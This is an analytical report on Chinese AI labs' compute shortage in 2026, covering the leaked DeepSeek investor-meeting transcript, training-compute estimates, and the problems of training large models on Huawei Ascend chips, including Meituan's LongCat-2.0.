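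Lin's ratio looks too high as a comparison of countries, since the United States probably has about five times as much computing power as China, but it is more plausible as a comparison between OpenAI and his own team. His point about serving customers may matter more than the ratio. If a Chinese lab has 10 units of compute and uses 80% of them to serve customers, it has 2 left for research. A rival with 100 units that uses half for customers has 50 left, so a tenfold gap in total compute becomes a 25-fold gap in research compute. Lin also recalled that the Qwen team used to test its pretraining ideas on a model with 1.8 billion parameters because it didn't have enough compute to run every experiment on one with 7 billion, which was itself a small model.

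Yao Shunyu, who had left OpenAI to become Tencent's principal AI researcher, thought the chance of a Chinese company leading was "quite high". He said that if compute became the bottleneck, China would need more chipmaking capacity, especially lithography machines, and better chip software. He also mentioned the weak Chinese market for business software, but gave more weight to a shortage of people willing to take very risky bets. In his view, Chinese researchers quickly reproduce a method once someone has shown it works, but hesitate over problems that may have no solution. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) attributes odds of under 20% to the speakers in general, though only Lin gave a number and Yao disagreed with him.

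Scarce compute may be part of the reason Chinese labs are cautious. Lin said that rich labs seem to waste chips training many things that turn out to be useless. A lab with enough chips to absorb such failures can also take on risky research, so more compute might change some of the culture that Yao described. Yao himself attributed this culture mainly to the business environment and China's later start.

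The complaint about compute came up again on 27 March at the Zhongguancun Forum, a technology conference in Beijing. *China's AI leaders warn of compute crunch* (2026), from Trivium China, a research firm that follows Chinese policy, covers a panel with Yang Zhilin, founder of Moonshot; Zhang Peng, chief executive of Z.ai; Luo Fuli, head of Xiaomi's MiMo models; and Xia Lixue, co-founder of the AI infrastructure company Infinigence. The report is useful mainly for showing that the concern extends to Moonshot and Xiaomi. "Crunch" is Trivium's word, and the report gives little idea of how severe the shortage was.

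By July some people in the industry sounded calmer. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Graylin, a fellow at the Asia Society, describes conversations at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He found that labs still wanted more high-end chips but had reorganised their work around the shortage, which he calls "a managed condition rather than a crisis". Practitioners told him that Huawei's accelerators were about two generations behind the leading ones, and that adapting models to Chinese chips took a lot of engineering time. He reports that frontier training still relied largely on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the labs accessed through partners abroad.

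Graylin concludes that the controls measurably burden Chinese labs, which have not fully got around them at the frontier, but that tightening them further would achieve less and less. He wrote before the remote-access rule of November 2026, which targets the renting of chips offshore. If labs were coping with the shortage by renting Blackwells in Malaysia, the rule may make it much harder for them to cope.

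### Is the Liang transcript genuine?

Liang met investors online in May 2026 (on 20 May, according to OODA Loop's *DeepSeek’s Liang Wenfeng Breaks His Silence*), while DeepSeek was raising outside money for the first time. The round raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), including 20 billion from Liang himself, according to Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. In late July, a document titled *梁文锋四小时投资者交流会实录全文(完整版)* ("Full transcript of Liang Wenfeng's four-hour investor meeting") spread across the Chinese internet. A note at the top says that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it.

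The meeting almost certainly took place. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek's financing insider information exposed*, described the "four-hour meeting" on 18 June, a month before the leak. The best support for the contents is that institutional investors in DeepSeek vouched for the transcript, as 李 and 温 (2026) report in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么*, published in the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily. DeepSeek did not answer the newspaper's questions.

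Bloomberg had not verified the posts, according to its article *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026). But the article also reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that DeepSeek suspended its second funding round partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of his comments. Forged comments could also have angered him, but DeepSeek could then have denied them. *Low profile, high AI ambition* (Feng, 2026) reports only that the company did not officially confirm the document.

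The transcript is therefore very probably genuine in substance, but its exact wording is less reliable because it is full of speech-recognition errors. In the passage on the largest models, for example, Liang appears to say that DeepSeek can't afford to "call" one, where 李 and 温 print "train". The published versions seem to come from one recording, so their agreement on a number shows only that they copied it correctly. In *The DeepSeek Thesis*, ChinaTalk suspects that whoever leaked the transcript did not fully trust Liang's plan, so the leaker might have been selective about what to include.

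### What Liang said about compute

Liang told the investors that DeepSeek believed in scaling, the practice of improving models by making them larger and training them on more data. He said a lack of compute kept DeepSeek from scaling further. He chose the size of each model based on what his chips could handle, and did not think that size was enough. He said that people in Silicon Valley who talked about reaching the limits of scaling were describing their own situation, and that Chinese labs were nowhere near those limits.

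Liang said DeepSeek had about 20,000 "H-equivalents", presumably meaning H100s or H800s. Most had arrived in the previous month or two, and more machines, nearly all from Nvidia, were due over the following months. SemiAnalysis's earlier estimate of 50,000 chips for DeepSeek and High-Flyer is compatible with this only if most of those chips were H20s or High-Flyer kept many for itself. Even 50,000 H20s amount to only 7,500 H100-equivalents.

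Liang wanted to spend the entire 50 billion yuan on chips within six months and would gladly have paid a premium, but he didn't expect to find enough for sale. He said DeepSeek's purchasing department would have done extremely well if it managed to spend 20 billion yuan in 2026. Huawei had allotted DeepSeek 16,000 of its new Ascend 950 chips, while the big internet companies were getting well over 100,000. Liang considered the 16,000 equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, enough to train a model of DeepSeek's current generation but not the next.

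In the transcript he said the world's largest model, an American one, has about 800 billion active parameters, while the largest Chinese models have some tens of billions. He said training a model that large would take 50,000 GB300s, Nvidia's current Blackwell product, or 200,000 Ascend 950s, not counting the chips needed for research. DeepSeek couldn't afford this, he said, even if it spent the whole 50 billion yuan. That is $148,000 for each of the 50,000 Nvidia chips, far above the usual price outside China, so Liang must have been including other costs, expecting a very large premium, or exaggerating.

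He attributed every difference between Chinese and American labs to compute, including the difference in talent, because researchers with few chips run fewer experiments and learn less. He said Chinese labs were short of compute because Chinese companies couldn't buy the chips and invested far less capital than American ones. He also complained that China had too many companies building large models, which spread its chips thinly. US export controls explain why the companies couldn't buy the chips, but not why they invested less or why there were so many of them.

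Liang gave inconsistent estimates of how far behind DeepSeek was. Within one answer he put the lag at 12 months, 12 to 18 months, 6 to 12 months and then two years. Zhang reports only the estimate of 12 to 18 months, together with Liang's claim that DeepSeek had used a twentieth of American labs' compute. Those two figures are consistent with each other. If effective compute grows 13.8-fold a year at DeepSeek and the American labs, as Epoch AI's estimates suggest, a twentyfold shortfall means a delay of about 14 months (log 20 ÷ log 13.8 ≈ 1.14 years). The delay would be shorter if DeepSeek got more out of each chip.

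### Would it really take 50,000 GB300s?

Engineers estimate the computation for a training run with the approximation

C = 6ND,

where C is the number of operations, N the number of active parameters and D the number of tokens, the short pieces into which a model's text is split. The 6 is there because each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model predicts a token and about four more when the training program works out how to correct it.

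The formula needs values that Liang did not give, so the estimate depends on these assumptions:

- N is 800 billion. This is Liang's own figure, and outsiders can't check it because the leading American labs don't publish the sizes of their models.
- D is 30 trillion tokens. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion. At AGI-Next, Tang said that training data had grown from 10 to 30 "TB", presumably trillions of tokens, and might reach 100.
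- A GB300 counts as one B300, with a peak speed of 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations a second.
- The chips achieve a third of their peak speed. V3's training took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. At full speed its 2.788 million H800-hours could have delivered 9.9 × 10²⁴, so DeepSeek got a third.

The training run then takes 6 × (8 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 1.44 × 10²⁶ operations. At a third of their peak speed, 50,000 GB300s perform about 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations a day, so they would finish in 40 days.

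The Huawei figure depends on the speed of the Ascend 950, which Epoch AI estimates is roughly half that of an H100. The table shows how long the run would take on each set of chips with three different amounts of data.

| Training data | Operations | 50,000 GB300s | 200,000 Ascend 950s | DeepSeek's 20,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 trillion tokens | 7.2 × 10²⁵ | 20 days | 25 days | 126 days |
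| 30 trillion tokens | 1.44 × 10²⁶ | 40 days | 51 days | 253 days |
| 100 trillion tokens | 4.8 × 10²⁶ | 133 days | 169 days | 843 days |

Liang's figure of 50,000 GB300s is plausible, though somewhat high. A lab can train on 30 trillion tokens in 90 days with about 22,000. It needs all 50,000 only for a faster run or for closer to 70 trillion tokens. The formula also leaves out failed runs and reinforcement learning, which could easily account for the difference.

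He counts four Ascend 950s as equal to one GB300, which slightly favors Huawei. Epoch AI puts the ratio at five to one, so matching 50,000 GB300s would take 250,000 Ascends. The table also assumes that Huawei's chips would run at a third of their peak speed, as DeepSeek's H800s did. At only a sixth, the run with 30 trillion tokens would take over three months instead of seven weeks.

The last column is consistent with another of Liang's remarks, that DeepSeek could force through the training of a model of that size but could not do enough research first. On these assumptions, training the model would occupy all of DeepSeek's chips for more than eight months, during which the company could run no experiments and serve no users.

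DeepSeek's next planned model size looks much easier to train. Liang hoped to begin training a model with about 150 billion active parameters at the end of 2026 or, more likely, in 2027. Training it on 30 trillion tokens would take 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations, or about 47 days on the chips he already had, so the final run alone can't explain the wait. Earlier experiments and the compute needed to run such a model for users probably explain some of the delay, and unfinished design or data work may explain the rest.

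### Limits that more chips would not remove

Liang said that a lack of compute is the only thing keeping Chinese labs from catching up, and Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China’s compute bottleneck* (2026) presents this as his view, but he also said several things that contradict it.

An investor asked Liang whether DeepSeek would spend more on the later stages of training. In a translation by the Singapore consultancy Momentum Works (2026), he answers that the gap there was mainly in high-quality annotation, in which people write or grade examples for a model to learn from. He says the bottleneck was time, and that more money or more chips would hardly help. Chinese labs had been working on annotation seriously for only about six months, and he expected them to handle it fairly well within a year. He was inconsistent about money, because earlier in the session he had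 called annotation too expensive for a company with DeepSeek's capital. Still, half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data, which suggests that chips were not the only constraint.

Liang said that demand rather than compute would ultimately limit DeepSeek's revenue from business customers. DeepSeek priced its service so that a machine paid for itself in ten months, and he thought a lower price would attract little extra use. At that rate of return, he would have bought more machines to serve customers if there had been enough work for them. DeepSeek had once set a high price for a new model because it feared too much demand, but later cut the price to a quarter of that.

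This is nearly the opposite of what Lin said about Qwen, where deliveries took up most of the compute. Both could be right, because Alibaba runs a large cloud business with many kinds of customers, while DeepSeek had no sales staff and made no great effort to find customers. A compute shortage can limit DeepSeek's training without limiting its sales. Liang's forecast also dates from May, and demand for AI can change a lot in half a year.

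The problem Liang considered most important, continual learning, also needed few chips. He thought the next big advance would be a model that keeps learning on the job, as a new employee does. Nobody had found a method that worked, and he thought finding one would depend on ideas and luck. Chips matter more once a lab has to test a promising idea at scale, but if Liang is right about the next advance, American labs' larger stocks of chips give them less of an advantage in finding it.

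Liang once said that DeepSeek lacked neither money nor resources, and that its only real risk was losing its staff. This is hard to reconcile with his complaints about chips unless he was talking about whether DeepSeek would reach AGI at all. He said other setbacks would delay it by about a year at most. This is close to the strongest version of the efficiency claim, that scarcity delays a good lab but doesn't stop it.

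Liang was also optimistic about Chinese chips. He said they would struggle to replace Nvidia's if DeepSeek could buy Nvidia's freely, but the shortage was forcing everyone to make the alternatives work. He added that AI could now write much of the missing software, and that the programming language TileLang made it easier to move code between chips. Liang called TileLang DeepSeek's own, though 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026) notes that a team at Peking University developed it. He expected people to stop worrying about the software within a year. He thought chip production would remain too low for about three years, but probably not for five.

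Liang put Huawei two years behind Nvidia because Nvidia shipped the GB200 in 2024 and Huawei's Ascend 950 systems were due in late 2026. Epoch AI expects a wider gap, with Huawei's chips three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. It also expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Liang would write off an Nvidia chip over five years but a Huawei chip over three at most, because after that the Huawei chip would use too much electricity for the work it did.

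### Lobbying, excuses and costly admissions

All these speakers had reasons to talk about chips. Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026) reports an analyst's suggestion that the speakers in January were lobbying Beijing to let them buy H200s. The timing fits, since Washington had announced in December that it would allow the sales and Beijing had not yet decided. The moderator closed the panel by calling for more capital and compute. At the conference in July, Chinese contacts openly asked Graylin and colleagues for access to TSMC and for companies to be removed from American restriction lists. Several also argued that a shortage of compute makes labs cut corners on safety, which supports their case for easing those restrictions.

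The speeches don't fit a campaign to import H200s well. Tang talked about closed American models, Yao wanted better Chinese chipmaking, and Lin hoped that engineers might one day design models and chips together. Liang had also blamed chip bans in July 2024, long before anyone was discussing H200 imports. More importantly, companies don't normally press a reluctant government for imports they have no use for. Lobbying could lead them to exaggerate the shortage, but there is probably a real one.

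The suspicion that leaders are making excuses is harder to dismiss. A founder whose models lag would rather blame chips than his own staff, and claiming to have done the work with a twentieth of the compute is also a boast. Liang was raising money to spend on chips, so he had a strong reason to stress how much they mattered. One of his investors, the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, is state-owned, so an appeal for government help might have reached officials who could provide it.

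Some statements carried risks for the speakers, which makes them more credible. Tang said that the gap might be widening just after Z.ai went public, when its new shareholders would have preferred to hear something else. Lin called the question about China's chances "dangerous" but still gave a low number. The practitioners in Shanghai told a visiting American that frontier training depended on Blackwells abroad, four months before Washington restricted that route. They took little personal risk, however, because Graylin does not name them.

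Liang said DeepSeek needed Huawei's cards less than the internet giants did because it could buy some "non-compliant" ones. He didn't say whose rules those cards broke, but the remark could invite an American investigation of DeepSeek's suppliers. DeepSeek therefore had a way around part of the shortage, but it would have no reason to take that risk if it could get what it needed legally. The host of the meeting evidently knew this was sensitive, because he begged the investors not to pass on any numbers, including the number of cards.

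Liang also spoke against his own interest when he told investors that he would struggle to spend their money on chips, that demand would limit his business revenue, and that more capital would not speed up annotation. Anyone who believes the first statement for that reason should also believe the other two. He had nothing to lose by claiming that compute explains every difference between Chinese and American labs, and his own account of annotation contradicts that claim. His narrower claim that DeepSeek would buy far more training chips if it could find them is much more credible.

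## What goes wrong when large models are trained on Chinese chips?

Labs can now train a large language model from scratch on Chinese accelerators, but they need many more chips and much more engineering than they would with Nvidia's. In 2025 DeepSeek reportedly tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, failed, and went back to Nvidia. In June 2026 the food-delivery company Meituan released a model as large as DeepSeek's biggest and said it had used only Chinese hardware.

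### Why training is harder than inference

A company serves users by running copies of the finished model, each on one machine or a small group of machines. If one copy fails, another takes over.

Training a large model splits one calculation across thousands of chips. Each chip processes its share of the text and calculates how the parameters should change. The chips then exchange and add up these results and update the parameters. No chip can start the next step until the slowest one has finished, so one slow chip or connection delays the whole cluster. If a connection breaks, the run usually stops, and engineers have to restart it from the last saved copy of the model.

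The risk of a link failure grows with the size of the cluster. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication software for large clusters, gives an example in which the link between each chip and the network fails once every five years. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, a link would then fail every 26 minutes on average. The paper adds that partial faults can be just as harmful. Slowdowns caused by congestion last 72 minutes on average, long enough to affect thousands of training steps.

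Training also requires more from the software than inference does. It runs the model backwards as well as forwards to work out the corrections, so engineers need a second set of fast routines for every part of the model. Small arithmetic errors that would hardly change one answer can also build up over weeks of training until the run fails.

### Speed, memory and links

The Ascend 910C was Huawei's main training chip in 2025 and early 2026.

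| | Ascend 910C | Nvidia H100 | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit speed (trillion operations a second) | 752 | 989 | about 2,500 |
| Memory | 128 GB, split between two dies | 80 GB | 288 GB |
| 8-bit floating-point arithmetic in hardware | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chips in one tightly linked system | 384 | 8 | 72 |

A lab can make up for slow chips by using more of them, as long as they can exchange data quickly. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 of its 910C chips so that they work almost as one machine. SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek R2 model release reportedly held back by faulty Huawei chips* (2025) reports Huawei's claim that the system beats Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 NVL72 on raw speed, memory and bandwidth, though it uses much more power. The speed claim is right on paper. Huawei's 384 chips, at 752 trillion operations a second each, total about 289,000 trillion, while Nvidia's 72, at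 about 2,500 trillion each, total 180,000 trillion. But Huawei needs more than five times as many chips to get 1.6 times the speed, and each additional chip is another part that can fail.

*SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a July report from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, has the most detailed measurements of what happens inside such a system. The institute's engineers further trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter V4-Pro on 910C chips to solve planning and scheduling problems. The research group included Huawei and used at least 1,000 of the chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*.

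The engineers divided the time for each training step into four parts:

step time = calculation + exposed communication + pipeline waiting + other idle time.

Exposed communication is data transfer that the chips can't do while calculating. Pipeline waiting happens because different groups of chips hold different layers of the model, and each group must wait for the one before it. With the standard open-source set-up, communication took up 52.2% of the chips' working time.

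Much of this traffic came from a shortage of memory. Each of the 910C's two dies has its own 64 GB, and the software treats the dies as separate devices, so the standard set-up had to split individual layers across four devices, which then had to keep exchanging partial results. The engineers also rejected DualPipeV, a scheduling method based on one DeepSeek devised for V3. It would have roughly doubled the memory taken up by parameters, and a method that needed less memory already filled up to 54.6 of the 64 GB. So at least one of the methods DeepSeek used to train efficiently on its H800s is hard to use on the 910C.

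The links between chips performed well. V4-Pro is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text to a few of its specialised parts, or experts, on different chips. This traffic can overwhelm a slow network, but it took only 14.5% of the communication time. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's technical report on the model, puts the bandwidth requirement at one gigabyte a second for every 6.1 trillion operations a second. A 910C at full speed would therefore need about 122 gigabytes a second. An ordinary 200-gigabit network connection carries only 25 gigabytes a second, which is why Huawei's tightly linked systems matter so much for models of this design.

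### Number formats and failure rates

V3's low-precision arithmetic used 8-bit floating-point numbers, which take half the memory of 16-bit ones and run twice as fast on Nvidia's chips since the H100. The 910C has no native support for DeepSeek's 8-bit format, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. The H100's speed advantage over the 910C therefore grows from 1.3 times to 2.6 times for a lab that trains in this format. In August 2025 DeepSeek released V3.1, which uses a variant of the format that the company said would suit the next generation of Chinese chips.

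Failure rates are harder to compare, because Chinese companies have said little about how often their clusters stop. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites Meta's count of 419 unexpected interruptions, or about one every three hours, during 54 days of training Llama 3 on up to 16,384 Nvidia H100s.

Microsoft reports in *SIGMA* (2025) that jobs on more than 1,440 chips of a new accelerator, which it doesn't name, ran for a median of only 2.67 hours before something failed. That is fewer than 4,000 chip-hours between interruptions, compared with about 51,000 for Meta, so interruptions were roughly ten times as frequent per chip. (The exact ratio is uncertain because Meta's figure is an average and Microsoft's a median.) A cluster of 50,000 chips would stop about once an hour at Meta's rate and about every five minutes at Microsoft's early rate.

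Microsoft's engineers fixed most of these problems within months. They tested machines before each job, detected faults automatically and cut restart time from two and a half hours to under ten minutes. By July 2025 they had kept a job running on 2,048 chips for more than 79 hours.

Errors in arithmetic took the engineers longer to track down. A bug in one routine for calculating corrections took four days to find. Another model collapsed because the engineers had chosen poor starting values for some of its parameters, a mistake unrelated to the hardware. They lost 15 days of training and spent two weeks finding the cause. Engineers using a mature chip can usually assume that the arithmetic is right and look for the mistake in their own design, but on a new chip they have to check both.

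### Software

Programs for Ascend chips use Huawei's CANN software and HCCL communication library, so programmers have to adapt tools written for Nvidia's CUDA or write new ones. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) reports that the Ascend version of vLLM, a popular program for serving models, rewrites large parts of the original and still offers only some of its features. vLLM is used for inference, which is easier than training.

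*SLAI T-Rex* shows that the 910C's software is much less efficient for new operations than for established ones. Routines for ordinary matrix multiplication, which every model uses and Huawei's programmers had already optimised, kept the chip's matrix unit busy 85% to 95% of the time. The routine for the backward pass of DeepSeek V4-Pro's new attention method kept the chip's arithmetic units busy less than 10% of the time and spent most of the rest moving data.

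The engineers rewrote the slow routines, partly with an AI agent, and merged many small operations into larger ones. One routine became almost 12 times as fast, but the attention routines gained only 10% to 25%. The engineers also changed how they divided the model among the chips. Together, these changes raised utilisation, the share of a chip's maximum speed that goes to useful operations, from 11.67% to 34.22%. Each chip therefore did almost three times as much useful work in the same time.

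The improved figure compares well with results on other hardware:

| Training run | Chips | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, 2024 | 2,048 Nvidia H800s | about 33% |
| Pangu Ultra MoE, 2025 | about 6,000 Huawei Ascends | 30.0% |
| Microsoft's Sigma-MoE, 2025 | 2,048 of an unnamed new chip | 21.08% |
| V4-Pro, further training, 2026 | Ascend 910Cs | 11.67%, then 34.22% |
| Beam, 2026 | Nvidia B300s | 21% |

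Huawei reports the Pangu result in *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), and the last row comes from *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The V3 figure is calculated from the model's published chip-hours.

Higher utilisation doesn't show that Ascends are now better than Nvidia's chips, because utilisation is a share of each chip's own top speed. A B300 at 21% performs about 470 trillion useful operations a second, while a 910C at 34% performs about 260 trillion. The models also differ in design, and some are harder to run efficiently. The Shenzhen engineers also worked at a much smaller scale than a frontier lab. Their published stability test ran for 800 steps on 128 devices, using V4-Flash, a model less than a fifth as large as V4-Pro. The test finished without errors, but it is weak evidence that a run on 50,000 chips would do the same.

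### DeepSeek's failed R2 run

The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese authorities had urged DeepSeek to switch from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's after it released its R1 model that January. DeepSeek tried to train R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips but had persistent technical problems, and it could not complete a successful training run even with the help of Huawei engineers sent to its office. It returned to Nvidia's chips for training and kept the Ascend chips for inference. DeepSeek had planned to release R2 in May but had not done so by mid-August, by which time its American competitors had released models better than R1.

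This account of the failed run comes entirely from people the Financial Times did not name. SiliconANGLE attributes the same story to three anonymous sources who spoke to Reuters, but it was probably working from Reuters' summary of the Financial Times report, so it shouldn't count as a second confirmation. Patel and colleagues wrote in September that using Huawei's chips had delayed DeepSeek's next model, and that they had reported this before, but they don't say how they knew. If their information was independent, it makes the story more likely. The story also fits the difficulties that Microsoft's engineers later described with a different new chip.

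The accounts don't specify which Ascend chips were used, how many there were, or whether the run failed in pretraining or reinforcement learning, so it is unclear what went wrong. The Decoder mentions industry complaints about the stability, interconnects and software of Chinese chips in general. A run can also "fail" because it is too slow to be worth finishing, even if the chips don't crash.

It is also unclear to anyone outside DeepSeek how much of the delay was due to Huawei's Ascend chips. TrendForce's *DeepSeek R2 Model Launch Reportedly Delayed Amid Huawei Ascend Chip Hurdles* collects several other explanations. Reuters had reported in June that Liang was dissatisfied with R2's performance, and the Chinese site Mydrivers blamed poor Chinese training data and a severe shortage of high-end Nvidia chips. These explanations can all be true, since a lab that loses months on a failed run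 has less time to improve its model. DeepSeek's next generation, V4, came out in April 2026, eleven months after the planned date for R2.

If the story is right, Beijing bears much of the responsibility for the lost time. DeepSeek evidently had Nvidia chips to go back to, and it tried the Ascends because officials asked it to. American policy also contributed. According to SiliconANGLE, the pressure from Beijing came after Washington stopped sales of the H20 in April. In that case, DeepSeek could hardly have trained a model on unfamiliar chips by May, so the release would probably have been delayed anyway.

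Ritwik Gupta, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told the Financial Times that Huawei was having "growing pains" and that it was only a matter of time before leading models were trained on its chips. Meituan released its model less than a year later.

### Which models have labs trained on Chinese chips?

Huawei had already trained a large model on its Ascend chips by the time DeepSeek's attempt became public. The model, Pangu Ultra MoE, has 718 billion parameters, slightly more than DeepSeek's V3, and Huawei says it performs about as well as R1. So the chips were good enough to complete a training run of this size in 2025, at least when Huawei ran the training itself.

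| Model | Parameters | Training done on Chinese chips | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's Pangu Ultra MoE, May 2025 | 718 billion | All | About 6,000 Ascends |
| Z.ai's GLM-Image, January 2026 | About 16 billion | All, according to Z.ai | Ascends |
| DeepSeek's V4-Flash, April 2026 | 284 billion, 13 billion active | Part, according to Huawei | Ascends |
| Meituan's LongCat-2.0, June 2026 | 1.6 trillion, about 48 billion active | All, according to Meituan | About 50,000 chips, probably Ascends |
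| DeepSeek's V4-Pro, as adapted in Shenzhen, July 2026 | 1.6 trillion, 49 billion active | Later training only | At least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs |

GLM-Image shows that a second company could use Ascend chips for a complete project, but not that Z.ai could pretrain its main language models on them. The model generates images and is about a hundredth the size of LongCat-2.0, and its larger part started from a language model that Z.ai had trained earlier.

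In mid-June, Shen (2026) wrote in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* that no top Chinese model was known to have been pretrained on Chinese chips. Meituan had already opened a preview of LongCat-2.0 on 24 April. Insiders cited by the Chinese outlet Jiemian, whose report GMT8 Press relayed, said Meituan had trained the model on 50,000 to 60,000 Chinese cards. Meituan made the claim publicly when it released the full model on 30 June.

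Meituan's *LongCat-2.0*, the page that accompanies the model, reports that pretraining used more than 35 trillion tokens and "millions of accelerator-days", and that engineers never had to return to an earlier saved copy of the model to rescue the run. The page describes the hardware only as "AI ASIC superpods", where ASIC is a general term for a chip designed for one kind of work. Meituan's announcement described a "50,000-chip domestic compute cluster", according to The Next Web's *China’s Meituan says its new AI model was trained on domestic chips*.

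Meituan very probably used Huawei chips, since it said it used HCCL, Huawei's own library (Shen, 2026, *Meituan debuts China’s biggest AI model trained on local chips*). The exact chip is less certain. The widespread belief that it was the 910C comes from outsiders, who inferred it from details such as 64 GB of memory per die (xyzlabs, *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*).

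Meituan's engineers worked on the same problems that Microsoft and the Shenzhen team describe. 杨 (2026), in *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布*, reports that they cut the daily failure rate by more than 70% with automatic recovery and a cluster that could shrink or grow during a run. They also wrote routines that give exactly the same result each time, so that they could detect faulty arithmetic. Better scheduling and use of memory raised utilisation 1.5-fold, and the cluster eventually processed over a trillion tokens a day. Meituan doesn't give the starting failure rate, however, so failures could still have been frequent after the cut.

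### How efficient was Meituan's run?

By a rough estimate from Meituan's figures, its chips averaged at most about 8% of a 910C's peak speed, or 16% if Meituan counted each die as an accelerator. By the formula C = 6ND, pretraining took about 6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion = 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations. Meituan reported "millions" of accelerator-days, which means at least two million, so each accelerator performed at most 5 × 10¹⁸ useful operations a day.

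At a trillion tokens a day, 35 trillion tokens take 35 days. Running 50,000 chips for that long uses 1.75 million accelerator-days, close to the two million assumed above.

xyzlabs, however, relays a utilisation of more than 30%. At that rate about 15,000 of the 910Cs would have been enough to process a trillion tokens a day. Perhaps the higher figure describes the best stretch of the run, or Meituan used only part of its cluster at any one time. The formula also leaves out the extra work of attention over very long texts, and the total of accelerator-days may include restarts and tests. Whatever the reason, the project as a whole got much less out of its chips than the headline utilisation suggests.

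DeepSeek trained V3 in about 116,000 chip-days on H800s, with each chip performing 2.8 × 10¹⁹ operations a day. Meituan's chips therefore did at most about a fifth as much useful work per day as an H800, although a 910C has about three-quarters of an H800's rated speed. Some of this difference comes from the 8-bit floating-point format, which DeepSeek used and the 910C does not support in hardware. The estimate of one-fifth assumes that "millions" means two million, and a larger number would lower it.

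All this assumes that Meituan is telling the truth about the hardware. Anyone can download the model, but they can't tell from its parameters which chips trained it, and Meituan had a reason to please Beijing by announcing a Chinese success. The claim is still more likely true than not, because a cluster that large involves many engineers and suppliers who could contradict a false account, and Jiemian's insiders gave about the same number of chips two months before Meituan did. The model is also useful. Meituan reports a score of 59.5% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of programming on real software projects, which is just above OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and well below the 69.2% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

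Meituan had much longer to work on the problems that stopped DeepSeek, which had a few months. Meituan began adapting its software to Chinese chips in 2023, according to 王 in *美团开源万亿参数大模型 LongCat-2.0，五万卡国产算力全流程训练*.

### What did DeepSeek use to train V4-Pro?

DeepSeek has not said what problems, if any, it had training models on Chinese chips. When V4 came out, Baptista reported for Reuters that DeepSeek had trained V3 and R1 on Nvidia's chips but had not said whether it did the same with V4. Huawei announced that its chips were used for part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller model, but made no such claim for V4-Pro. Quartz (2026) also reported that it was unknown how the work was divided between Huawei's and Nvidia's chips.

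Shen writes that V4-Pro used Chinese chips only for inference. An unnamed senior official in the Trump administration said that DeepSeek had trained V4 in China on Nvidia's most advanced chips, despite the export controls. The official offered no public evidence and had an interest in attributing DeepSeek's success to evasion.

*DeepSeek-V4* reports that DeepSeek tested its method for exchanging data between experts on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, so its engineers had working Ascend code, though DeepSeek published only the Nvidia version. The reported speed gains are for inference, including the stage of reinforcement learning in which a model generates large numbers of answers. Ascends could have generated those answers for V4-Flash, which would make Huawei's statement true even if all the pretraining was done on Nvidia chips.

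The Shenzhen group's engineers started with the V4-Pro model that DeepSeek had already finished and published, so their work does not prove that DeepSeek trained it on Huawei's Ascend chips, although some readers have taken it as proof. If anything, the work is weak evidence that DeepSeek did not. The open-source recipe the engineers began with reached under 12% of the chips' speed, and the routine for the backward pass through V4-Pro's attention was among its slowest parts. DeepSeek would have needed a good version of that routine to pretrain the model on Ascend chips, though it could have written one and kept it private.

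DeepSeek could also have trained V4-Pro without Huawei chips or banned ones. With 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens, pretraining took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, three times as many as V3's. At V3's efficiency, that would take 8.2 million H800-hours, or 68 days on 5,000 H800s. DeepSeek very likely had access to that many. It therefore most likely pretrained V4-Pro on Nvidia chips, possibly older ones it had bought legally.

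Huawei's position in inference had improved a great deal by then. DeepSeek gave Huawei, but not Nvidia, early access to V4. TrendForce reports that Huawei's entire current range of chips could run both versions on the day of release, whereas chips other than Nvidia's usually took months. It also reports that Huawei supplied sample code for further training.

### Huawei's next chips

In September 2025 Huawei announced that it would release its Ascend 950 chips in 2026, the 960 at the end of 2027 and the 970 a year later. The training version of the 960 is now due in early 2027.

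Huawei's 950 handles 8-bit floating-point numbers in hardware, and the lack of this was one of the 910C's main handicaps. Huawei rates the 950 at 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, but in 16-bit arithmetic it is only about half as fast as an H100 and slower than the 910C. A lab therefore gains from the new chip only if it trains in 8 bits, as DeepSeek does. That probably explains why DeepSeek was preparing its number format for Chinese chips a year in advance.

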